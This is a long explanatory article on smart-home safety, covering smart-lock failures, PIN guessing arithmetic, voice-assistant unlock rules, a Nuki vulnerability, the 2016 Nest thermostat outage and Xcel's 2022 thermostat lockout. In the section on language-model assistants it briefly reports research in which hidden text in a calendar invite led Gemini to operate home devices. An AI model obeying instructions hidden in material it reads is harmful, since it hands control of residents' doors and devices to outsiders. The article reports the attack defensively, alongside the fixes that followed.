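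Schlage's Sense Pro, released in June 2026, uses the phone's distance, speed and direction to unlock only as the owner reaches the door, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Schlage Sense Pro*. Gizmodo's *Schlage Sense Pro Review* found it reliable over a few days of use, but so short a test could easily miss an error that might happen once a year.

Better measurements solve the problem of the wrong door unlocking and should help when someone is in a room beside the door. They do not fully solve the problem Ho and colleagues identified, that being close to a door does not mean wanting to open it. Someone who walks up to their porch to water the plants approaches the door much as they would to go in.

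### When the app is wrong about the bolt

A door can also be insecure while the app shows it as locked. Pidnebennyi found a lock whose strike plate, the metal plate on the frame that receives the bolt, was just under two millimetres out of place. The bolt stopped short and the door was easy to force, but the lock had passed its automatic calibration. On another door, the wooden frame had slowly given way until a gentle push with the shoulder could open the door, yet the lock still reported that it had locked successfully. Some locks register the bolt as fully extended once the motor has run for a set time or met a certain resistance.

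The same assumption also causes the opposite error. One lock beeped and reported that it was open while its bolt still caught the edge of the frame. Google's *Troubleshoot Nest × Yale Lock locking or unlocking problems* warns of both errors and explains that they can arise if the owner calibrated the lock with the door open.

A false report of "locked" is worse than an unwanted unlock that appears in the log, because it gives the owner no reason to check. Pidnebennyi recommends a sensor that detects whether the door is closed, so that the bolt does not extend while the door is open. In one of his cases, extending with the door open bent the bolt. The sensor would not detect a bolt that stops two millimetres short in a closed door, so the best test is still to pull on the handle.

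### The tenants who sued for a key

Tenants often have no say in which locks they use. In September 2018, the owners of a building on West 45th Street in Manhattan installed Latch smart locks to control access to the lobby, mailroom and elevator. Tenants could open them with a phone app or a keycard. *Metal keys beat smart locks in NYC legal battle* (Sophos News, 2019) reports that five tenants sued in October, and mentions complaints that people with impaired vision found the locks difficult or impossible to use.

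The tenants also feared that the owners could track them through the app or the card, and found the app too complicated, according to Gothamist's *Hell's Kitchen Landlord Sued For Keyless Entry System Agrees To Provide Keys* (2019). The owners replied that they had installed the system for security after a burglary and that tenants could switch off location tracking. Latch said its software did not collect GPS data. Tenants with a keycard did not need a smartphone, but a card still depends on a working electronic reader and can leave a record of who came in.

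In May 2019 the owners agreed to hand over metal keys, and a judge approved the settlement. One tenant guessed that his key had cost $2 at a hardware store, so the owners could have offered this fallback cheaply from the start. The tenants spent thousands of dollars to get it. The settlement does not determine whether other landlords may refuse to provide metal keys, although the tenants' lawyer called it a victory for tenants throughout New York.

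In The Real Deal's *NYC seeks to rein in keyless technology in apartment buildings* (2019), Latch said that all its products for apartment doors also accepted a mechanical key. New York's housing code already required apartment doors to have a deadbolt that people can open with a key from outside and a thumbturn from inside. A 2022 New York City Council bill, *Int. No. 695*, proposed to define a key as a piece of shaped metal, so a card would not count. It would also require owners to supply keys for both the building's entrance and the apartment, with locks that work without an app, keypad, card or face scan.

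### Locks without a keyhole

The Schlage Sense Pro has no keyhole. Owners can open it hands-free, by tapping a phone, with a code or through the app. The battery lasts up to six months, and if it runs out, owners can power the lock temporarily through its USB-C port, according to WiFi HiFi's *Schlage Sense Pro* (2026).

The main security argument for leaving out the cylinder is that intruders can pick or drill it. The argument is reasonable, given how quickly Hunt's locksmith opened an ordinary lock. Chinese rules for electronic locks also treat the emergency cylinder as a weak point. If a lock has one, the cylinder must withstand at least 15 minutes of attempts to break or open it, and Beijing Administration for Market Regulation's *主要不合格项目说明* lists drill resistance among the main requirements that inspected products failed. Removing the keyhole also prevents a former tenant from keeping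 a copy of the key, although people can still share or guess codes.

How much security this adds depends on how burglars get in. It makes no difference to one who breaks a window. A stronger cylinder would also reduce the risk of picking while keeping a way in that needs no electricity.

As an invented example, suppose a lock has no key but four electronic ways to open it, each unavailable on 1% of attempts, independently of the others. All four would be unavailable together only once in 100 million attempts. But if the motor they share fails once in 10,000 attempts, the owner is locked out about that often, or once in seven years at four entries a day. A fifth electronic method would change almost nothing because it would use the same motor. A separate key that does not depend on the motor would cut lockouts to about one in 100,000 attempts, even if it were at hand and working only nine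 times out of ten.

The USB-C port helps when the battery is empty, but it cannot open the lock if the electronics or motor have failed. A keyless lock therefore suits a house with a second, keyed door better than a flat with only one entrance, provided that somebody carries the key to the other door or leaves it with a neighbour.

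## PIN codes and confirmations as a second check

A PIN code in a smart home can be an alternative to another check or an added condition. On a lock with a fingerprint reader, the code is usually an alternative, so a resident whose finger the reader rejects can type the code instead. This lets the resident in more often, but it also gives a stranger another way to try. With a voice assistant, the code is usually an added condition, so a spoken request to unlock the door has no effect until somebody also gives the code. This makes entry harder for both residents and strangers.

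### The arithmetic of the two jobs

Let $a$ be the chance that a stranger gets past the fingerprint reader and $b$ the chance that they guess the code. If either one opens the door, the stranger stays out only when both attempts fail, so

$$P(\text{stranger enters}) = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are small, this is almost exactly $a + b$. The owner is locked out only if both routes fail. Suppose the reader rejects the owner on a share $r$ of attempts and the code fails on a share $s$, perhaps because the owner has forgotten it. If the failures are independent, the chance of a lockout is $rs$.

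If the door requires both the fingerprint and the code, a stranger's chance of getting in falls to $ab$, while the owner's chance of being refused rises to $1-(1-r)(1-s)$.

Suppose a fingerprint reader accepts a stranger's finger once in 50,000 tries, and the lock allows five guesses at a random four-digit code. There are 10,000 such codes, so five guesses succeed once in 2,000 times. Suppose also that the reader rejects the owner 2% of the time and the code check rejects the owner 1% of the time.

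| What opens the door | Stranger gets in | Owner is refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint only | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Code only | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either | 1 in 1,923 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Both | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 34 |

When either a fingerprint or a code can open the door, the code accounts for about 96% of a stranger's chance of getting in. A perfect fingerprint reader would lower that chance from 1 in 1,923 to 1 in 2,000. A random six-digit code would lower it to 1 in 40,000 with the existing reader, so the reader's accuracy, which a maker may advertise, matters less than the code.

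The owner's figure of 1 in 5,000 is probably too optimistic because a dead battery disables the fingerprint reader and the keypad together. Other problems affect only one of the two checks. Wet hands, for example, can stop the reader from working without affecting anyone's memory of the PIN.

### How people choose codes

Most codes are not random, because people choose them. Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, had 1,220 people in the United States choose a PIN on their phones as if they would use it to unlock the phone. They then simulated an attacker who knew nothing about the owner and tried codes in order of popularity, based on earlier collections of PINs and passwords.

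| Guesses allowed | Random four-digit codes guessed | Chosen four-digit codes guessed | Chosen six-digit codes guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 16.2% | 13.3% |

With six guesses, the attacker found 3.5% of the four-digit codes people had chosen, nearly 60 times the rate for random codes. A lock that allowed six guesses would let in about one stranger in 29, no matter how good its fingerprint reader was.

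The two extra digits made no statistically significant difference at any of the three limits. Markert and colleagues suggest that people know many memorable four-digit sequences, such as dates, but few six-digit ones, so they choose simpler codes. People may also believe that a longer code is safe whatever its digits are. A fingerprint reader can encourage a similar mistake, since people easily forget that the code still opens the device.

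Makers can forbid the most popular codes. Apple's phones warned people who chose one of 274 four-digit codes but let them keep it. In a study that copied this arrangement, 19 of the 28 people who saw the warning kept their code, and a simulated attacker found 13 of those 19 codes within 100 guesses. When the researchers banned 2,740 codes, the attacker found only one of 127. However, these participants needed about three attempts and 25 seconds to settle on a code, compared with one attempt and eight seconds without a ban. A simulation suggested that banning about a tenth of all four-digit codes would be the best compromise.

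These people were choosing phone codes, and a family might choose differently for a door that children and grandparents also have to open, though it would be surprising if its codes were harder to guess. The simulated attacker was a stranger. A neighbour or former partner would probably guess more codes, because people most often based them on dates, especially birthdays and anniversaries. A household can avoid this problem by drawing its code at random. That takes some effort in the first week but little after that, since people remember a code they type every day.

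### Attempt limits

A short code is only useful if the device limits guessing. According to eufy's *How does the Smart Lock C33's Wrong-Try Protection work?*, five wrong codes in a row disable that lock for three minutes. If the lock allows five more tries after each pause, 100 guesses require 57 minutes of waiting. On the Android versions that Markert and colleagues examined, the pauses grew longer, so 100 guesses required nearly 11 hours of waiting. iPhones stopped accepting guesses altogether after ten.

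A front door needs less protection than a phone in one respect, because a thief can take a phone home but has to stand at a keypad in view of the street. A holiday home that stands empty for weeks lacks this advantage. Longer waits after each wrong code would help there, and they would rarely trouble a resident who mistypes a code once or twice.

Attempt limits can also lock out the owner. On Sifely locks, too many wrong codes block fingerprints and key fobs as well as the keypad for five minutes, unless the owner opens the lock with the app. A child playing with the keypad could keep a parent with a valid fingerprint waiting outside. The two routes are no longer independent, so the calculation that gave 1 in 5,000 does not apply. Blocking only the keypad would avoid this with little loss of security, because the fingerprint reader contributes just 4% of the stranger's chance in the example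 above.

### Shared, temporary and default codes

If everyone in a household shares one code, it has to be changed for all of them when a cleaner or lodger leaves. With a separate keypad code for each person, which August offers for guests, the owner can delete one person's code without changing the others.

Each additional code on a lock is another one that a stranger might guess. With ten random four-digit codes, five guesses succeed about once in 200 times, ten times as often as with a single code. A duress code counts towards the total too. The added risk is a reason to delete unused codes and to use six random digits on a lock with many users.

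A temporary code expires on its own, so nobody has to remember to delete it after a weekend guest or tradesperson leaves. If the guest's train is late and the code has expired, the lock will correctly refuse it, and the guest will have to contact the host. Setting the expiry a few hours after the planned end of the visit prevents most of these cases and adds little risk.

The default code set at the factory is sometimes the same on every unit of a model. Anyone who has read the manual can then get in on the first try, so a limit on attempts doesn't help. Makers can remove this risk by having the lock reject all codes until the owner has set a new one. Otherwise, the owner has to change the default before installing the lock.

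### What voice assistants require

Voice assistants need a second check because they also hear people who should not be able to open the door. Tedee's *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?* gives the example of a caller speaking an unlock command into an answering machine next to a smart speaker. Digital Trends' *Siri may open your smart lock-enabled doors to anyone who asks nicely* describes a real case in Springfield, Missouri, where a loud voice command to an iPad in the living room opened a man's front door.

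Google sets the rules for its assistant in Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect their devices to it. The assistant can ask for a yes or for a PIN. When somebody says "Unlock the door", the following happens:

1. The assistant sends the command to the lock maker's service.
2. The service declines and replies that it needs a PIN.
3. The assistant asks the person for their security code.
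4. The assistant sends the command again, this time with the code.
5. The service checks the code and unlocks the door if it is right.

If the code is wrong, the assistant can ask again. After too many failures, the lock maker can end the exchange and send the person to its app. The lock maker can also choose not to ask for a code in some situations, such as when a key fob is close to the door.

Google will not certify a product unless it requires a PIN for actions such as unlocking a lock, opening a door, garage, gate or window, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, and restarting a router. A yes is enough to lock a door or arm an alarm. The difference makes sense because a resident who is inside can easily undo an unwanted locking but cannot undo a theft. The camera rule stops a burglar from switching off a camera by voice, but it also stops a guest who wants privacy in the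 living room.

Asking the user to say yes before the device acts helps catch misheard commands. In one example from Google, the assistant asks whether the user wants the air conditioner to heat the room to 28 degrees, so someone who said 18 can correct it. A yes offers less protection when the assistant wakes by mistake, because it is much more common in conversation and on television than the correct four-digit PIN. Google therefore recommends against relying on a yes for security devices.

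Alexa's voice unlocking is off until the owner enables it in the app, according to Amazon developer documentation last updated on 30 September 2026. Schlage's *What you need to know to use Amazon Alexa* explains that the owner must then set a four-digit PIN, which Alexa requests every time. After three wrong PINs, Alexa disables voice unlocking until the owner enables it again in the app. Owners can also include unlocking in a routine, a series of actions that one phrase or event starts, but should test whether the routine still requires the PIN.

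Alexa's limit of three PIN attempts is stricter than a timed pause because a stranger cannot wait and try again. Markert and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew exactly which PINs were most popular would guess 3.8% of user-chosen four-digit PINs in three tries, compared with 0.03% of random ones. A visitor can use up the three tries as a joke, but the owner loses only voice unlocking and can still use the key or keypad.

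Instead of asking for a spoken code, Apple requires people to unlock their phone or other device before Siri will unlock a door, according to its *Control your home with Siri*. iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* describes the same approach for Apple's speaker, which at the time could not tell one voice from another. Users had to confirm the request on a phone or tablet with a face, a fingerprint or a passcode. This check depends on the device being locked, so a tablet that has no passcode or is left unlocked on a table offers little protection against someone speaking to it through a window.

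| Assistant | Before unlocking a door | After wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | Spoken PIN, which the lock maker checks | Lock maker can send the person to its app |
| Alexa | Owner enables the feature, then a spoken four-digit PIN each time | Disabled after three, until the owner re-enables it |
| Siri | Unlocked phone or other device | The device's own limit applies |

### Codes that other people can hear

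A spoken code works well against commands from a television, an answering machine or a stranger outside a closed window, which are unlikely to include it. It offers little protection against people who spend time in the home, because anyone who hears a resident say the code can use it later. The assistant's servers also receive the code, and it may remain in the account's saved recordings or transcripts.

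An overheard PIN is a greater risk if it also works outside the voice assistant. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Arm My Security System* (2018), customers could disarm their alarm by voice with either their existing four-digit PIN or a separate one for Alexa. Someone who overhears the existing PIN can also disarm the alarm at the keypad, while a separate PIN works only through the speaker and is easy to replace. Schlage recommends changing the spoken PIN regularly, which limits how long an overheard one remains useful.

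Amazon has stronger options for cars. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* lets carmakers protect voice unlocking with a PIN tied to Alexa's voice identification or with a one-time password, which also requires the owner to register a mobile number. Someone who overhears a one-time password can't reuse it later. But the carmaker can instead choose an ordinary PIN of at least four digits, which someone can overhear and reuse, just like the PIN for a front door.

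A home could also use one-time passwords, but someone who has to take out a phone to read one might as well unlock the door with the phone. The spoken PIN is weak because it preserves the convenience people wanted from a voice assistant. Even with a PIN, voice unlocking adds another way into the house, which is a small risk on top of those from the keypad and lock, so households that rarely use it are safer leaving it off.

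### When the check refuses the owner

Any added check inevitably rejects some legitimate requests. In the forum thread *Google home pin issues with the eufy smartlock*, an owner reports that the assistant rejected the PIN that opened the lock, and several others had the same problem. One found that the assistant required a different code, which belonged to a separate security setting. Separate codes limit the damage if someone overhears one, but they only help if owners know that there are two. The assistant might have prevented the confusion by asking for "your voice code" instead of "your security code".

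In another thread, *Siri not working with HomeKit when phone is locked* (2022), a driver complains that Siri would not open the garage while the phone was locked. This rule protects against someone who has stolen the phone, but it also means the driver has to handle the phone in the car. A garage remote would be a better fallback than weakening the rule.

According to documentation by the hobby developer riddix, Google has disabled voice unlocking for locks that use Matter, a common standard for connecting home devices from different makers, although owners can still unlock them in the Google Home app. A buyer who expects to unlock the door with a spoken PIN may therefore be unable to.

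### Assistants built on language models

Older assistants matched speech to a fixed set of commands. Assistants built on language models, such as Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+, interpret looser requests and can draw on emails, calendars and documents. This gives them more chances to misunderstand and exposes them to more text that the resident did not write.

Smart home systems handle risky actions unevenly in 2026. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a post on the forum of the lock maker Wyze, Joe reports that a shortcut in his car used to ask for his PIN and open the lock, but that Gemini does not support security features that need a PIN. He now relies on automatic unlocking by location, which he calls "very hit or miss". Refusing an action is safer than confirming it badly, but in this case the refusal led a user to replace a PIN check with unlocking based on his phone's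 location.

The change can be permanent for speakers. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* warns that a home that switches to Gemini cannot return to Google Assistant. Residents who depend on opening a door by voice, for example because of limited mobility, should check whether their lock will still work that way before switching.

Amazon's security rules appear to have changed less. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons*, updated in October 2025, includes locks and alarm panels among the devices Alexa can control. Unlocking remained off by default a year later. Alexa+ users can also require a four-digit voice code for purchases, according to Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday*. The code doesn't stop the assistant from announcing the name of a gift that has already been ordered; a separate setting controls that.

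Requests for information can need a check as much as commands do. Gemini can answer spoken questions about what a home's cameras recorded. The household's managers can let everyone ask, including guests and children, or only people whose voices Gemini recognises. Without that limit, a guest who can't unlock the door might be able to ask when the family usually goes out.

Researchers have shown that hidden text in material an assistant reads can make it operate home devices. According to ChannelNews' *Gemini AI Hijacked via Google Calendar in Smart Home Attack*, Google worked with the researchers from February 2025 and in June announced better detection of unsafe content and a user confirmation for high-risk actions. Google (2025) also describes a notice that tells users when its defences have blocked something suspicious and links to an explanation. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar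 invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that Google says it has fixed the specific flaws, but that experts warned similar ones remain a serious risk.

A confirmation helps here because hidden text that produces a request can't also press a button on the resident's phone. It fails if the resident agrees out of habit. In Markert and colleagues' study, about two thirds of the people who saw a warning about their PIN dismissed it, whether the PIN had four digits or six. The warning concerned a PIN they had just chosen, so people may take more care over a question they did not expect. But if an assistant asks about every lamp, its users will get used to saying yes. Confirmations should be rare and should name the exact action, such as "Open the bedroom window?", so that residents notice when they didn't ask for it.

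### When the lock does not check properly

A code protects a door only if the lock's software enforces it. In *A smart lock opens the front door* (November 2026), Rojas reported eleven flaws in products from the Austrian lock maker Nuki. The security company NCC Group had already reported them to Nuki on 20 April 2022 and published them on 25 July that year, according to its *Technical advisory multiple vulnerabilities in Nuki smart locks*.

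In the flaw that Rojas emphasises, the lock did not properly check which accounts were allowed to send which commands. Rojas writes that the lock obeyed devices that had never proved they were authorised. *CVE-2022-32507*, a summary from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a narrower flaw, in which accounts with few privileges could send some commands that Nuki had meant to reserve for accounts with more. That is still serious, and INCIBE rates it 8.8 out of 10, but it does not mean that any nearby phone could open the door. The researchers told SecurityWeek that some of the other attacks required physical access to a device.

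NCC Group did not say how many users were affected. Nuki released fixes for all the flaws on 9 June 2022, 50 days after the report and more than six weeks before the details became public. Nuki lists the fixed versions as 3.3.5 for the Smart Lock 3.0 and 2.12.4 for the Smart Lock 2.0. Its list also includes a March 2022 fix to a security check whose random numbers were sometimes not truly random.

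The 2022 update fixed the fault more than four years ago, but owners who never installed it are still exposed. Changing the PIN would not help them, because the fault is in the software that is supposed to ask for it.

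## Thermostats and the loss of manual control

A thermostat doesn't normally require a code, because anyone who feels cold should be able to turn up the heating. In two well-known failures, residents could feel that the temperature was wrong but couldn't change it at the thermostat. In January 2016, a software fault shut down Nest thermostats, and in August 2022, a Colorado utility locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers on a hot afternoon.

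### How a thermostat decides

A thermostat compares the room temperature with a target, called the setpoint. When the room is too cold, it closes a circuit that turns on the furnace or boiler. A small margin keeps the heating from starting and stopping too often. With a setpoint of 68°F (20°C) and a margin of half a degree, the heating starts below 67.5°F and stops above 68.5°F. Air conditioning works the same way in reverse.

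Several things besides turning the dial can change a smart thermostat's setpoint. The simplest is a schedule. Thermostats made by ecobee come with three default programmes, Home, Sleep and Away. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, analysed records from 1,263 of these thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025. In 63.4% of the homes, people used only these defaults and seem to have left the settings alone after installation.

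The setpoint can also depend on whether the home seems occupied, which Nest products infer from motion, sound and phone location, or on preferences the software has learned from earlier choices. Many electricity companies also pay customers to let them adjust thermostats when demand is high, an arrangement called demand response. On a summer afternoon, ecobee's version cools the home in advance and then raises the setpoint for the peak hours. About 20% of American homes with a smart thermostat, or some four million, take part in such a programme, according to Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*.

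### What turning the dial changes

When a resident changes the temperature by hand, the type of hold determines how long the new setting lasts. A temporary hold usually lasts until the next scheduled period. If someone turns up the heating at 9 pm and the Sleep programme starts at 11, the house cools again overnight. A permanent hold lasts until somebody cancels it, so a family that forgets about it may heat an empty house for a week. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which describes software for simulating the energy use of groups of buildings, counts any departure from the set programme as an override and generally treats it as a sign of discomfort.

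A learning thermostat also uses manual changes as training data. If a parent turns the heating up to 74°F at 3 am on several nights because a baby is ill, the software may record warm nights as the household's preference and keep the house too hot after the baby has recovered. Residents may not realize that their earlier changes caused the overheating, because it appears days later.

The mildest remedy is to delete the unwanted entry from the schedule. Google's *Restart or reset a Nest thermostat* also describes a reset that erases the whole schedule, including any temperatures the residents entered. They must then create a new schedule or wait for the thermostat to learn one. A separate reset erases the record of when people are home or away, which is useful after moving the thermostat to another room.

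### When the thermostat wrongly decides that nobody is home

When a thermostat wrongly detects an empty house (a false positive), the harm depends largely on the gap between its Home and Away temperatures. In homes that used only ecobee's defaults, Méndez and colleagues found typical indoor temperatures of about 72°F in Home mode and 71°F in Away mode, a difference few people would notice. In another 40 homes, whose owners tolerated much wider swings, the winter heating setpoint fell from about 65°F in Home mode to 58°F in Away mode.

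A January 2012 update let Nest owners set the Away temperature as low as 40°F (4°C) or turn the heating off, according to Google's *Nest thermostat software update history*. These settings save more energy in an empty house but make it more serious if the thermostat switches to Away while someone is home. Someone who is frail and sits still for hours is especially at risk, since a motion sensor can easily miss them and the cold can harm them sooner. Raising the Away temperature protects them even if the sensor doesn't improve.

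### The Nest failure of January 2016

Nick Bilton, a *New York Times* writer, had set his Nest thermostat to 70°F overnight. His crying baby woke him at 4 am, and he found the thermostat off and the baby's room at 64°F. His account, which appears in NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, drew wide attention to a fault that many users had already complained about on Nest's forum.

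The cause was a software update. Nest said in a notice that version 5.1.3 or later could make a thermostat unresponsive or stop its battery from charging properly until it shut down. Matt Rogers, a co-founder of Nest, said the bug arrived with an update in December and "didn't show up for about two weeks". Google's update history lists version 5.1.3 under 17 November 2015 and version 5.1.5 under 10 December. These dates may still be consistent with Rogers's account, because an update can take a few weeks to reach every thermostat and the notice also covered later versions.

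The delay makes this kind of fault hard to catch. As with smart locks, a maker can send an update to a few homes first, but a trial of several days would have missed a bug that took two weeks to appear.

eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016) lists the symptoms. Some thermostats became slow, disconnected from Wi-Fi or warned of a low battery, and others stopped controlling the heating entirely. Turning the ring on a dead Nest had no effect, because the ring only passes the resident's choice to the software, which needs the battery. This was a common-cause failure, like those in some smart locks. The Eclectic Light Company's *IoT* criticised Nest for providing no fallback for a low battery and advised owners to keep a traditional thermostat ready.

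Nest sent out a repair automatically, but a thermostat without power can't download one. Its owner had to follow a nine-step procedure, which MacTrast's *Software Bug Leads to Nest Thermostats ‘Chilling Out’ Their Owners* reproduces:

1. Pull the display off its base on the wall.
2. Connect it to a charger or computer with a USB cable.
3. Disconnect it after about ten minutes.
4. Hold down the ring for ten seconds or until the display turns off.
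5. Press the ring again to restart it.
6. Reconnect the cable.
7. Charge it for an hour, then return it to the wall.
8. Check over the next hour that the battery isn't losing charge.
9. Read the voltage in the settings menu, since the thermostat shuts down again below 3.6 volts.

Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* points out that owners could not fix the thermostats remotely, so pipes could freeze and burst in the homes of people on holiday. One owner complained on Twitter that his Nest was offline while he was travelling and that the company had no solution.

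A rough calculation shows how much time such an owner has. Without heating, the indoor temperature falls towards the outdoor temperature $T_o$ approximately as

$$T(t) = T_o + (T_s - T_o)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $T_s$ is the starting temperature and $\tau$ describes how slowly the house loses heat. In an invented example, a house starts at 70°F when it is 20°F outside. If $\tau$ is 50 hours, the house is at 64°F after six hours and reaches freezing after about three days. A draughtier house with a $\tau$ of 25 hours is at 59°F after six hours and freezing after a day and a half. Pipes in an outside wall can freeze earlier, because the wall is colder than the room. A family asleep upstairs therefore has a cold night, while a weekend home could flood before anyone visits.

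Getting help was slow. An owner quoted by Fine Homebuilding (2016) woke to a house at 60°F, made four calls, spent more than two hours on hold, and then found that the restart did not work. Nest offered to send an electrician to people who could not manage the procedure. Kent Goldman, a San Francisco resident who had a similar problem in November, was on hold for more than an hour, and while waiting he went to a hardware store and bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25.

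Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of its customers, but reports differ on what this figure measures. Bilton's account refers to customers in general, and Engadget's to affected customers. If the figure covers all customers, it includes everyone whose thermostat never failed. For example, if the bug had hit 1% of customers, half of the broken thermostats would still have been out of action. Nest called the affected share a "small percentage" but did not give a number.

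It is also unclear which models failed. *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (Higginbotham, 2016) limits the fault to the second generation, while The Eclectic Light Company includes all three generations then on sale. Nest's instructions covered all three.

Owners with burst pipes had little legal recourse. The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* notes that Nest's terms barred class actions and sent disputes to private arbitration. According to a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, customers had to travel to San Francisco for arbitration and keep the terms confidential, so they could not warn other buyers.

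### Heating that came on by itself

Higginbotham had the opposite problem in December 2015, when her Nest thermostat sometimes raised the temperature at night from 68°F to 76°F, her summer setting for air conditioning. The company first blamed the thermostat's connection to her garage door opener, although the opener's maker confirmed that the opener could not set a temperature. She disconnected it, and the house overheated again a few nights later. The company then blamed her fitness tracker, and the problem stopped after she disconnected that too.

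That doesn't prove the tracker was at fault, since the trouble may have ended for another reason. Nest had also told a customer that an app called Numerous was turning up her heating. The app could only read the temperature, and a Nest engineer agreed with its developer that the app could not have changed it. About two months later, the developer was still waiting for an explanation. Nest acknowledged a server problem that made it hard to trace faults involving other companies' products.

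In this case the thermostat still had power, so residents could presumably turn it down once they woke up. But they could not prevent it from happening again, because the company they had to ask did not know the cause. A log of which service requested each change would have revealed the cause much sooner.

### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme lets the utility raise customers' thermostat settings on hot days. In Colorado, participants received $100 for joining and $25 a year, and they could normally opt out of an adjustment. On a Tuesday in August 2022, they were unable to opt out for the first time in the programme's six years.

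Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel confirmed the lock affected 22,000 customers and lasted for hours. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* gives the programme's Colorado enrolment as 22,190, out of 1.5 million customers, so the lock apparently affected everyone enrolled. It is unknown how many of them tried to change the temperature.

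Tony Talarico tried to adjust the thermostat at his partner's home in Arvada when it was about 90°F outside, but it was locked at 78 or 79°F (26°C) and displayed a message about an "energy emergency". Some customers on social media reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

Xcel explained that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. Utilities have to match supply and demand at all times. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that if they can't, they may have to cut off power to whole areas in turn. An area without power has no air conditioning at all, so a setpoint of 79°F is milder for most people. Xcel also stressed that customers had chosen to join the program and received money for it.

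Talarico complained that he had not known Xcel could lock him out. To him, an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire. Xcel told customers on its website that they could opt out at any time, but that on rare occasions a system emergency could trigger an event they could not override. The lock was consistent with the published terms, though a customer could easily remember only that they could opt out.

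Xcel already knew that it was communicating poorly. A 2021 evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Guidehouse, included in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), found that participants generally learned of an event while it was happening, from the thermostat or the change in temperature. The only advance notice came through the thermostat's app, and few people remembered seeing it. In April 2022 Xcel promised to improve its communication during the year.

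In Denver7's follow-up report after the lockout, an Xcel vice president again agreed that the company should look for ways to inform people better, and warned that more events were possible. One man said that Xcel had locked his thermostat although he had never joined, and that he was still waiting for a supervisor's promised call after more than a week. A woman in Greeley paid $99 for a technician, who found nothing wrong with her air conditioner. She was not in AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had joined an older Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on.

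The lock seems to have remained in use after that summer. In August 2026 AC Rewards stopped a Colorado woman from setting her thermostat below 79°F, according to KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026). She filmed the warning on its screen, as The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) reports. Yet Xcel Energy told customers on its enrolment page that month that they could "opt out of any event, any time". Either Xcel now states the exception for emergencies only in the detailed terms, or the promise is wrong.

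### How often people override a peak-demand event

Most participants don't opt out, although most programmes allow it. The largest count comes from *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021), which used data from 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in summer 2019. The overall override rate was 12.9%, and the average event began at about 3 pm and lasted three hours. The rate depended especially on outdoor temperature, event length, the household's earlier experience of events and how often its members normally changed the temperature.

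Other studies found similar rates. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* examined 403 ecobee thermostats in a 2019 programme run by Southern California Edison and found that about 15% of participants left each event. The length of the event made no difference, unlike in the larger study. A pilot by electric cooperatives, described in *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), had opt-out rates of 13% in summer and 6% in winter.

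These rates partly depend on how many people noticed the event. In Guidehouse's Colorado surveys, 20% of all respondents said they had opted out, compared with 44% of those who knew an event had taken place. If everyone who opted out knew about the event, fewer than half of the respondents knew about it. Better notice, which customers want, could therefore lead to more overrides.

Guidehouse also ran a "placebo" survey after a day without an event, and nearly half of the 83 people who completed it reported a change in comfort. So some of the overrides during real events would probably have happened anyway. Besides comfort, *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) lists control over expenses, the timing of activities at home and personal autonomy as motives.

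Recent work has added little to the counts. The 2025 paper cites a 2017 report for its figure of up to 30% of households, and Méndez and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2021 for the estimate that overrides cancel nearly half of the potential savings. The 2019 thermostat data suggest a much smaller loss of savings, of the same order as the 12.9% override rate. In the Southern California programme, overrides reduced the share of capacity that grid planners could rely on from 34% to 25%, a loss of about a quarter.

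By a rough estimate, the Colorado lock preserved about 3 megawatts of a possible 21. This assumes that each of the 22,190 homes would save 0.94 kilowatts, the average summer reduction in the cooperatives' pilot, and that 13% would have opted out without the lock. Colorado's homes may differ from those in the pilot, and the loss could be larger in a real emergency on a very hot day. If half of the households had opted out, it would have been about 10 megawatts. Letting one household in 20 opt out for health reasons would reduce the savings by only about 1 megawatt, so a utility could protect its most vulnerable customers and keep nearly all of the savings.

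### What different safeguards protect against

No single safeguard covers every failure described above.

| Safeguard | Wrong "nobody home" | Dead thermostat | Heating that won't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial that works offline | Restores the heat once someone notices | No help | Works if the software still responds |
| Minimum-temperature setting | Limits the cold | No help | No help |
| Separate mechanical thermostat | Limits the cold | Keeps the house above its own setting | No help |
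| Switch on the boiler or furnace | Usually no help | Some models can run the heating by hand | Turns it off |

A dial that works offline lets people adjust the heating during an internet outage, but in 2016 it depended on the same battery as the rest of the thermostat. A minimum-temperature setting, which Google calls a safety temperature, turns on the heating when the house gets too cold, even if the schedule or a mistaken Away setting would keep it off. This works when nobody is home, but only if the thermostat is working.

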